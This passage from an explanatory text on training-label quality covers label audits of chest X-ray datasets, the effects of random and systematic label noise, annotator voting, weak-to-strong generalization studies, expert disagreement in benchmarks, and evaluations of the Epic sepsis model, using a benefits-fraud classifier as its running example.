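After tracing the labels through their documentation, the auditor should have competent people label some of the cases again. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, did this for two widely used public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, which together contain about 600,000 images. The original labels were assigned by a program that extracted diagnoses from the radiologists' written reports, rather than by doctors labelling the images for the purpose.

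The program made some surprising mistakes. One report was for a patient with a history of lymphoma who had a fever and was being checked for pneumonia. Its conclusion was "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the image as pneumonia.

Two board-certified radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. They recorded whether they agreed with the label and, if not, proposed another. On MIMIC-CXR they agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels, and on CheXpert with 49% and 50%. Agreement varied widely by label. Both radiologists accepted at least 75% of the "no finding" labels in each collection, but neither accepted more than 40% of the lung cancer labels.

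Rafferty and Rajan then checked the written reports for the images on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label. The report supported the radiologist in 61 of 71 cases in MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 in CheXpert. (The MIMIC-CXR categories add up to 74, so at least one count is wrong, but the imbalance is too large for that to change the conclusion.) Most of the problem was therefore what Harvey and colleagues call annotator error. The annotator was a program, so the remedy is a better program. Some of the problem looks more like impossibility. The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because one accepted the label while the other saw nothing or could not make out the condition. Disagreement among experts also limits what any later test can establish.

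The design of this audit is worth copying, with some changes. The radiologists saw the existing label before giving their opinion, and people tend to confirm what they are shown, so the true rate of agreement may be even lower. It would be better to hide the label. Taking equal numbers from each category makes sense, because a random sample might contain hardly any rare diagnoses, but the resulting 52% is not the accuracy of the whole collection. Estimating that requires weighting each category's result by its real share of the images.

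The sample is also small. If a radiologist accepts 6 labels out of 20, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 12% and 54%. Even 54% is far too low for a decision that needs 95% of its positive labels to be right, so this sample is enough to reject the lung cancer labels. Approving labels takes a larger sample. Even if the checkers find no mistakes, they need 59 cases to rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 5%.

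The benefits office could run a similar audit in a few weeks. Suppose officials have suspected 10,000 of the million claims, and 60% of those suspicions are correct. Then 6,000 frauds are among the suspected claims and 4,000 are among the 990,000 that nobody suspected. The office draws 200 claims from each group and has them investigated without telling the investigators which group each claim came from. It should confirm fraud in about 120 of the suspected claims, which would put the fraudulent share of all suspected claims between roughly 53% and 67%, too low to justify stopping payments based on these labels.

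The other 200 would contain fewer than one fraud on average, and investigators would find none a little under half the time. Finding none would rule out only a fraud rate above about 1.5%, and 1.5% of 990,000 claims is nearly 15,000 frauds, more than officials have ever suspected. An audit of this size can show that the 1s in the column are unreliable, but the office needs a random sample of thousands of the 0s to estimate how many are frauds.

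## Working out what a model can learn from faulty labels

Suppose an audit finds that a tenth of the benefits office's labels are wrong. A model can still be more accurate than the labels it learns from if they contain random label error, meaning mistakes scattered without a pattern, such as a tired clerk's slips. Labels with this kind of error therefore don't have to be discarded. The saying "garbage in, garbage out" is much closer to the truth for systematic label error, where the mistakes follow a pattern, such as those from a manual that counts silence as fraud, because a model learns the pattern as if it were the truth.

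### Why scattered mistakes cancel out

Take a large group of past claims that look the same to the classifier, and let p be the true probability that a claim in the group is fraudulent. Annotators give each claim the wrong label with probability e, whatever the claim is like. A claim can get the label "fraud" because it is fraudulent and the annotator was right, with probability p(1 − e), or because it is honest and the annotator slipped, with probability (1 − p)e. The share of the group with the label "fraud" is therefore

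q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Training therefore moves the group's score towards q instead of p. Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so q falls on the same side of one half as p, and the more likely answer is still the more common label. If every claim in the group is fraudulent and annotators mislabel 20% of them, 80% of the labels are still "fraud". A model that answers "fraud" for the whole group is right every time, which makes it more accurate than the annotators.

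This takes more data, because random error pulls q towards one half. At an error rate of e, telling the two answers apart takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples, which is about 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information about the right answer, so more data doesn't help.

Random errors also leave the order of the claims unchanged, because a group with a higher p always has a higher q. If 10% of the office's million claims were mislabeled at random, 9,000 of the 10,000 frauds and 99,000 honest claims would be labeled "fraud". More than nine in ten "fraud" labels would be wrong, but with enough examples, a classifier could still learn from them how to rank claims for review.

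In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues showed how much random label error a model can tolerate. They took 50,000 images of handwritten digits, replaced some of the correct labels with random wrong ones, and trained a small neural network on them. The network misread 1.01% of the test images when all the training labels were correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

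The network could learn from mostly wrong labels because the errors were spread over nine other digits. When 80% of the labels on images of a 3 are wrong, each other digit gets about 9% of the labels, and "3" is still the most common at 20%. If all the wrong labels had been "8", the network would have learned to read a 3 as an 8. The limit of one half applies only to problems with two categories.

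Neural networks can also memorise individual wrong labels, which the derivation does not account for. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) summarises earlier research on how this happens. A network adjusts its weights after each small batch of examples. Correct labels pull the weights in the same direction, while random wrong labels pull them in different directions and largely cancel out. The network therefore learns mostly from the correct labels at first, and starts to fit the wrong ones once it has little left to learn from the correct ones. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) applied this by stopping training early. Networks trained on large, very noisy collections of images then matched networks trained on clean, expert-labelled ones, provided the noisy collections contained enough correct labels.

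### Four classifiers that failed together

Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, made training data steadily worse to see how it affected classifiers. They trained four classifiers on 5,869 short stretches of simulated DNA to identify which of three viruses each stretch came from: a Bayes classifier, a small neural network, a decision tree and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). Their accuracy on 6,000 new stretches ranged from about 74% to 86%. Karr and Ruane then changed each DNA base in the training data to a different one with a set probability, retrained the classifiers, and tested them again on the same 6,000 stretches.

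Accuracy fell steadily until the probability reached about 0.75, then collapsed for all four classifiers, with nearly every answer being "adenovirus". The classifiers agreed both when good data made them mostly right and when badly corrupted data made them all wrong in the same way. An office that trains two classifiers on the same labels can't treat their agreement as a sign that either is right.

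Karr and Ruane don't know why the collapse came at 0.75, and suggest that the figure is specific to their setting. The reason is probably that DNA has four bases. If a base changes with probability 0.75 and is equally likely to become any of the other three, the result is equally likely to be any of the four. The scrambled data then contain no information about the original, just as labels with a 50% error rate contain no information about the right answer. This would also explain why the collapse stayed at 0.75 when Karr and Ruane used longer stretches of DNA or started with data they had already scrambled.

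The study is less useful to an office with wrong labels than its title suggests, because most of the experiments corrupted the DNA and left the labels alone. Only one experiment changed just the labels, at random, and it tested three of the classifiers. Karr and Ruane call its results ambiguous. The random forest's answers began to shift when about 75% of the labels were wrong. The neural network behaved erratically and stopped naming one of the viruses at a much lower share of wrong labels. The number of DNA stretches that the decision tree assigned to each virus hardly changed, but those totals can stay the same while individual answers go wrong.

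Another experiment is more worrying for the office. When Karr and Ruane scrambled the training data for two viruses and left the third intact, the classifiers increasingly named the third virus whatever they were shown. Similarly, if investigators keep careful records on fraudulent claims and clerks keep sloppy ones on honest claims, a classifier may treat a tidy file as a sign of fraud. This is only an analogy, and Karr and Ruane say it would be "simply silly" to claim, based on one scientific setting, that such breakdowns are inherent in classifiers.

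### Why a strict threshold is harder to meet

Knowing the more likely answer is enough for some decisions, but the office has set a threshold of 0.95 for stopping payments. The formula for q can also be written as

q = e + (1 − 2e)p.

As p goes from 0 to 1, q goes only from e to 1 − e. With 10% random error, a claim that is certainly fraudulent gets a score of 0.90, because one in ten such claims is labelled "honest". A classifier whose scores match the labels can't go above 0.90, so it never reaches 0.95 and never flags anyone. More data of the same kind would only bring the scores for these claims closer to 0.90. If a classifier trained on these labels gives a score of 0.97, it has probably memorised examples, and the office shouldn't trust that score as a probability.

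If the office knows e, it can undo the squeezing by solving for p:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

A true probability of 0.95 corresponds to a raw score of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.86. The office can therefore act on raw scores of 0.86 and above and still meet its standard.

| Random error rate | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Raw score equivalent to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
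| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The correction magnifies any inaccuracy in the scores. At a 40% error rate, it turns a raw score of 0.59 into a probability of 0.95 and a raw score of 0.58 into 0.90, and few classifiers produce scores accurate to within 0.01.

It also magnifies mistakes about e. Suppose the office believes its error rate is 10% and acts on scores of 0.86 or higher. If the true rate is 5%, a score of 0.86 means a probability of only 0.90, so at the threshold one claimant in ten is honest, twice as many as the standard allows. If the true rate is 15%, the highest possible score is 0.85 and the office never acts. Overestimating the error rate therefore leads the office to act against too many honest claimants, while underestimating it makes the system too cautious.

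The office can't work out the error rate, e, from the labels alone. Suppose the highest scores level off at 0.90. The claims with those scores may all be fraudulent, with 10% of them mislabeled, or the labels may all be correct and 10% of the claims honest. To find out, the office has to reinvestigate a sample. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within two percentage points takes around 860 claims, drawn at random from those the rate is meant to describe.

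Real annotators also rarely make both mistakes equally often. If clerks miss 40% of frauds but wrongly record fraud on only 0.1% of honest claims, the scores run from 0.001 to 0.60, and a claim with a 95% chance of being fraudulent scores 0.57. If they miss 60% of frauds, even a certain fraud is more likely to be labeled "honest" than "fraud", so a classifier with the default threshold of 0.5 would flag no claims. The ranking still holds in both cases, because fraudulent claims are still labeled "fraud" more often than honest ones.

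The ranking can fail when the error rate varies from one kind of claim to another. Suppose half the claims have simple files, of which annotators mislabel 2%, and half have complicated files, of which they mislabel 18%. The average error rate is 10%, so the office stops payments at a score of 0.86. For a simple file, that score corresponds to a 0.875 probability of fraud, well below the standard. A complicated file can't score above 0.82, so the office never stops payment on one. The ranking also puts some claimants in the wrong order. A claimant with a complicated file who is certainly honest scores 0.18, while a claimant with a simple file and a 15% chance of fraud scores about 0.16, so investigators would visit the honest claimant first. To correct this, the office needs a separate error rate for each kind of file, estimated from a separate sample of investigated claims.

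### Mistakes that annotators share

The error becomes systematic when its rate varies so much that most labels are wrong for some recognisable group. Under the manual that counts silence as fraud, every claimant who stops replying is labelled "fraud", even if only 60% of them are frauds. A classifier that can detect silence then gives them all a score near 1. Random error kept the scores below 0.95, but this systematic error pushes them above it. The office would then stop payments to a group in which two people in five are honest. Training on more examples would make the scores more stable but would not correct them.

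Managers often respond to doubtful labels by hiring more annotators, which works if the annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time. Three annotators reach a correct majority when all three are right (probability 0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are right (probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five annotators, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

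Adding more votes doesn't correct a misconception that all the annotators share. In practice, annotators probably make some mistakes of their own and some that come from the manual. The middle column below shows the results if all annotators are wrong on the same 10% of claims, and each makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to be right 80% of the time overall.

| Number of annotators | All mistakes independent | Half the mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
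|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 90% | 80% |

Annotators' disagreements don't reveal the mistakes they share. Two annotators who disagree on about 18% of claims may each be right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, or each be right 80% of the time and share half of their mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a similar point for linear models that learn from several imperfect sources of labels. Disagreement shows how far each source is from the group's average, but the average itself may be wrong by an amount that disagreement doesn't show. They construct two situations in which the sources give exactly the same answers, yet a model trained on one source's labels is more accurate than that source in the first situation and less accurate in the second. Without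 some correct labels, no procedure can reliably distinguish the two situations.

When the condition being labeled is rare, most positive labels can be wrong even if annotators vote independently. If the five annotators label all million claims, their majority is wrong on 5.8% of them. It correctly identifies about 9,400 frauds but also labels about 57,000 honest claims as fraud, so only one in seven of its "fraud" labels is right. Using these labels directly to stop payments would harm many honest claimants, although a model trained on them could still be more accurate than the labels, for the reasons given above.

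### Learning from a weaker model

Developers increasingly use one model to label the examples on which they train another. The labelling model is often the more capable of the two, but researchers have also studied weaker models labelling examples for stronger ones, partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If a strong model can learn from a weak model's faulty labels without picking up its faults, people's faulty labels may also be good enough to train such systems.

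Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and the larger model trained on correct labels the student closed. For example, AlexNet, an early image classifier, correctly classified 56.6% of a set of images. A stronger model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The student therefore closed 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap, or 41.5%.

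Students almost always outperformed the models that labelled their data, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 supplied the labels. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded GPT-4 during training for being confident in its own answers, the figure rose to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles with the weakest labelling models, students closed almost none of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually closed about 10%.

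The student probably did well because it had already learned most of what it needed. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text that expresses opinions, so even poor labels are enough to indicate that the task is to judge sentiment. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic, since the training text contained many examples of people performing similar tasks. The benefits office should be cautious too, because a language model has probably been trained on a lot of text about fraud in general, but none about which of the office's claimants deceived it.

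### Which mistakes a stronger model copies

A larger model can cope worse with faulty labels than a smaller one, because training brings a model's scores closer to the labels and a larger model can follow them more closely. Suppose reviewers wrongly record fraud for self-employed claimants who were paid in cash in December. A small model that gives each fact a separate weight can't represent that combination, so it partly averages the mistake away. A larger model can represent it, and training will lead it to copy the mistake because doing so matches the labels better.

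There is some evidence that models learn to copy systematic flaws in their labels. *The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klawa, 2025) reports a 2021 finding by Northcutt and colleagues that high-capacity models often looked more accurate than smaller ones because they had learned these flaws, which the test labels shared. This is a second-hand account, and Klawa works for a company that sells labelling services.

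Burns and colleagues tested how patterns in the mistakes affect learning by comparing two sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of mistakes. One set came from a simpler model that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. For the other, the researchers flipped correct labels at random. Students were barely more accurate than the simpler model's labels but substantially more accurate than the randomly flipped set. An office therefore can't predict what a model will learn from its labels just by knowing that 80% of them are right.

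In an extreme version, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question that gave the labelling model's answer. The student could then match the labels by repeating that answer, and it closed 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the added sentence. Something similar could easily happen in an office if a claimant's file includes the reviewer's note that the claim "looks suspicious". A classifier can match the labels by copying the note and may learn little else.

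Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed with the labelling model's mistakes less often than smaller students did, which is evidence against the idea that larger models copy more. They suggest that one pretrained model's mistakes may be hard for another to reproduce, at least from limited data. The two findings are compatible if the kind of mistake matters more than the size of the model. A larger language model may detect almost no pattern in a small one's mistakes, whereas nearly any model could learn the rule "record fraud if the claimant doesn't reply". Burns and colleagues expect that very capable models will be good at imitating people, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than the mistakes in their experiments.

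Theoretical results are consistent with this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier proofs that a student can outperform its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai give an example of two cases in which the labels have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether it can represent the largest component of the labels' error.

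### What later experiments found

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report the most striking improvement since then in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had a small language model label which of two chat replies was better, then used those labels to train a model with about eight times as many parameters. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and closed at most 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents then searched for better methods and closed 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

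The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against correct labels, which allowed them to discard every method that didn't work. The benefits office would have no correct labels, so it couldn't have identified the winning method in this way.

One of the agents' methods handles error rates that vary from case to case. It starts with the larger model's judgment of each pair of replies before any training on the labels. It then estimates how often the small model errs on different kinds of cases, and gives the labels less weight where errors seem common. This closed 78% of the gap in the small experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their company's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The model's initial judgments were too weak to correct the labels.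 Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those judgments too crudely, but the method still depends on a second source of information good enough to correct the labels.

Other recent work suggests further conditions. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), students improved on their labels only if their earlier training suited the task, the labels were informative, and each training step was not too large. Better labels could not make up for unsuitable earlier training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students often became worse than their supervisors when the data changed between training and use. A benefits office faces such changes whenever the rules or the economy change. The researchers improved the results with a training procedure that learned how much weight to give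 each of several supervisors.

A model that performs well on average can also make serious mistakes that the average hides. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where a strong model is confidently wrong about examples in the weak model's blind spots. The paper suggests that the variance of the strong model's predictions may give an early warning. When a decision requires 95% certainty, these confident mistakes matter most because they pass the threshold.

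*Trust Functions* (2026) proposes removing doubtful labels before training. A separate model uses the labelling model's internal activity to predict whether each label is correct, and the student learns only from the labels that seem trustworthy. The benefits office could similarly train on the files its reviewers judge most reliably, but it would first have to identify those files. If reviewers have misunderstood the rule about lodgers, their confidence in applying it doesn't show which files they judged correctly.

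A moderate number of correct labels may be enough to decide which sources to trust. Li and Cai show that, for the linear models they study, the number needed depends on how many sources there are and how their predictions differ, not on the size of the student. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks that most developers now train. Still, it suggests that an office with three teams of reviewers could learn which team's labels to use by thoroughly investigating a modest sample of claims instead of relabeling the whole archive.

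## Testing against a better reference than the training labels

Developers usually set aside some of their labelled examples before training, perhaps a fifth, and use them afterwards to test the classifier. The test shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't show whether the labels are right. The same annotators labelled both sets under the same manual, so any systematic error in the training labels is in the test labels too, and a classifier that repeats the error is marked correct.

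The manual has reviewers record fraud whenever a claimant stops replying. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 such claimants, of whom 600 deceived the office and 400 had an innocent reason for not replying. A classifier that flags all 1,000 matches every label and scores 100% on this group. A better classifier that flags only the 600 who deceived the office would score 60%. An office that chose by test score would pick the worse classifier, and a larger test labelled the same way would only make it more confident in that choice.

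Random errors in the test labels do less harm. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect classifier scores 90%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better classifier still scores higher.

### What the office's labels cannot certify

To reach 95% precision, the benefits office can wrongly flag only about 0.048% of honest claimants. Suppose its test set has 100,000 claims labelled honest, but 1% of them are frauds that nobody caught. A perfect classifier would flag only those 1,000 claims. Each would count as a false positive, so its measured false positive rate would be 1%, about 20 times the permitted rate. A classifier that missed the same 1,000 frauds as the office, and flagged none of the honest claims, would have a measured rate of zero.

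Once the labels contain more errors than the standard allows the classifier to make, the measured rate mostly reflects the errors in the labels. To check a rate of 0.048%, the office would need far fewer than one in 2,000 of its "honest" labels to be wrong. Its records are much less accurate than that. In the earlier audit example, 4,000 of the 990,000 unsuspected claims were fraudulent, which is 0.4%, or about eight times the permitted rate.

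The office could investigate the 1,000 claims on which the classifier and the labels disagree. This is worth doing, and it would show that the perfect classifier was right about those claims. But it can't reveal mistakes that the classifier and the labels share. It would miss the claimants who stopped replying, because their claims are labeled as fraud and the classifier also marks them as fraud. The office therefore also has to investigate a random sample of the claims on which the classifier and the labels agree.

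### When the experts disagree

Experts could label the test cases instead, but they often disagree with one another. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a model as simple as a coin toss to work out how this disagreement affects test results.

Suppose the reference standard is the majority answer of a panel of experts, and let p be the probability that another expert with the same training gives that answer. If nine in ten experts agree on a case, p is 0.9. The new expert's expected accuracy is p. On 100 independent cases with p at 0.6, the expert has about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. With p at 0.9, the chance is more than 99%. If experts split evenly on yes-or-no questions, the new expert's expected accuracy is no better than random guessing.

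Precision suffers even more when the condition is rare. Let m be the share of cases that the majority calls positive. The expert correctly identifies a share mp of all cases as positive and wrongly adds a share (1 − m)(1 − p), so the expected precision is

mp / (mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)).

With 90% agreement and a prevalence of 1%, the expert's precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. Out of 10,000 cases, the expert would identify 90 of the 100 positive ones and wrongly flag 990 others. A benefits office that required 95% precision against such a panel would have to reject even its best investigator. The formula assumes that experts disagree with the majority at the same rate on positive and negative cases. Real experts may agree more often that a rare condition is absent, which would raise their precision above 8%.

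Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on CheXpert, one of the two X-ray collections that Rafferty and Rajan audited. A program assigned the labels in that audit, but the collection also has a test set of 500 X-rays that a panel of five radiologists labelled independently. The researchers compared the panel's majority answer with the answers of three other radiologists and four AI models. Where all five panel members agreed, the other three radiologists averaged an accuracy of 0.95. Where the panel split three to two, their accuracy was 0.63, close to the 0.6 that the coin toss predicts.

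The gap between people and models also depended on agreement. These are the results for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with Google's Gemini 3 as the model.

| Panel members who gave the majority answer | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All X-rays | 500 | 93% | 72% |

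The model seems nearly as good as a radiologist on the disputed X-rays, but it is 26 points worse on the clear ones. A test set with mostly disputed cases would have made the model and the radiologist look alike.

For enlarged hearts, the overall result did not show the gap between the model and the radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found. Gemini 3 scored 0.66 overall and the radiologists 0.68, but on the X-rays where the panel was unanimous, the model scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. The scores on unanimous X-rays are less reliable than they appear, because only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

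The paper's evidence from around 200,000 mammograms is weaker still. No independent doctor had read them, so the researchers simulated one by picking at random from the doctors' answers that made up the reference. Wherever those doctors agreed, the simulated doctor always matched the reference.

When experts score poorly, Elangovan and colleagues advise testers to report results separately for each level of expert agreement. They also advise stating how many cases each level contains, how many of those are positive and how many experts judged each one. On yes-or-no tasks, they distrust any overall score below 80%. They count an adjudicator's decision between two disagreeing experts as one more opinion. If a third investigator breaks a tie at the benefits office, the office should record the claim as a two-to-one split, because another investigator might have decided differently.

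This advice suits questions that have no answer apart from expert opinion. If a tenancy record shows when a claimant's partner moved in, the majority can be wrong about the date. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong if all its members follow the same faulty manual.

### Why low agreement is not a strict ceiling

The experts' consistency limits a model's accuracy only if the model answers like an expert picked at random. Elangovan and colleagues come close to saying that the limit applies to every model when they write that expected accuracy at p = 0.6 is 60% for people and machines alike.

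Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain kind of X-ray abnormal. A model that always answers "abnormal" will match the majority of a randomly chosen panel of five about 68% of the time. A single randomly chosen radiologist will match it only about 54% of the time, because 40% of radiologists would call the X-ray normal and the panel's majority usually would not. The model matches the panel more often because it always gives the more common answer, even though it has no more information about the patient than the radiologist has.

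There is also some evidence from simulations by Richie and colleagues, in which models reached an F1 score of 67% and people reached 57%. Elangovan and colleagues, who cite this work, say the gap is unsurprising because, with a 0.6 chance of success on each case, a score on 100 cases will fall between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time. Chance could explain a gap on a small test, but not the advantage in the example above, which would persist however many X-rays were in the test.

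Both sides accept that high scores usually go with high agreement. At the benefits office, a classifier can beat individual investigators at matching a panel by learning what panels usually say. Whether it also recognises fraud better than they do depends on whether the panels are right.

### Disputed answers in AI benchmarks

The benchmarks developers use to compare AI models are shared test sets with published answers, and they have the same problems. Elangovan and colleagues reanalysed three test sets for a standard language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each set has about 9,800 items, nearly all labelled by five people. On about 15% of the items in each set, only three of the five chose the official answer. All five chose it on 56% to 61% of the items.

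The disputed items make models harder to tell apart. On one of the sets, the best of four models beat the worst by 20 points where the annotators were unanimous and by 11 points where they barely agreed. An overall score close to 100% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match nearly every bare majority. It might have learned the annotators' habits or been trained on the answers.

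Other published answers are plainly wrong, like the flawed test labels that favoured larger models in the study by Northcutt and colleagues.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

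Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. Here, it is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who had sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of these cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

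In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, although the hospitals wanted help with the cases that clinicians miss or catch late.

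The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and they left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Their reference standard still relied partly on diagnostic codes, but they counted a code only if the patient also showed signs of inflammation and organ failure within a few hours.

It is hard to tell how much of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 comes from the labels, because the hospital and the patients changed as well. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) mentions another evaluation of the same model that used diagnostic codes as its reference and found an AUC of 0.83. We would expect this result if the model scores well against labels like those it was trained on, though this evaluation also came from a different hospital.

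Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

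The point about thresholds is fair for the number of alerts, but the choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC, and a higher one would have missed even more than 67% of the cases. The 183 patients had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time, so they are the people such a system should find. But the model raised alerts on 6,971 patients, or about 38 for each of those 183. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset, which is a disagreement about the reference standard.

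### Scores that follow the doctor

In 2024 another Michigan team looked more closely at timing, using the records of about 77,000 patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

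The researchers suspect that the model was detecting the doctors' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, those orders enter the patient's record, and the model's score rises. Its predictions then look accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from them. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

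A benefits office could make this mistake by testing its fraud classifier on closed files. By the time a fraud case closes, the file may contain an interview request, a suspended payment and a letter from the legal team. A classifier that uses this information will seem to detect fraud very well, but none of it exists when a new claim arrives.

### Better labels in the second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and its labels follow Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The second version's AUCs were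 only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

This test used the same definition of sepsis as the training labels, so it might have hidden a fault in that definition. Dutta and colleagues checked for this on 198,494 hospital visits, during which the model's scores were stored but not shown to clinicians. They compared the scores with Sepsis-3 and two other definitions: SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, which is meant for public health statistics.

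| Definition of sepsis | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (used in training) | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 |

One definition yields more than twice as many cases as another from the same visits, but the model ranks patients fairly well under all three. That is much better evidence than a high score under any one of them. It is also a reason to trust the second version more than the first. A study that Dutta and colleagues cite found that the first version's AUC fell to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. The second version's results mostly held up under similar restrictions, although its AUC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

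Most of its alerts are still false. In the four-system study, with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. Dutta and colleagues never saw precision above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached. The results also depend on what counts as one prediction, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems when they counted each visit once, and 0.72 to 0.83 when they counted every score.

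Sepsis-3 also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because it recognises a suspected infection by orders for cultures and antibiotics. A missed case of sepsis therefore counts as no sepsis, just as a fraud that nobody investigated counts as an honest claim. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that automated labels of this kind don't always match a physician's review of the records. The second version is better at predicting which sepsis doctors will eventually treat, but these studies don't show how well it finds the patients they overlook.

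### A drop in performance with good labels

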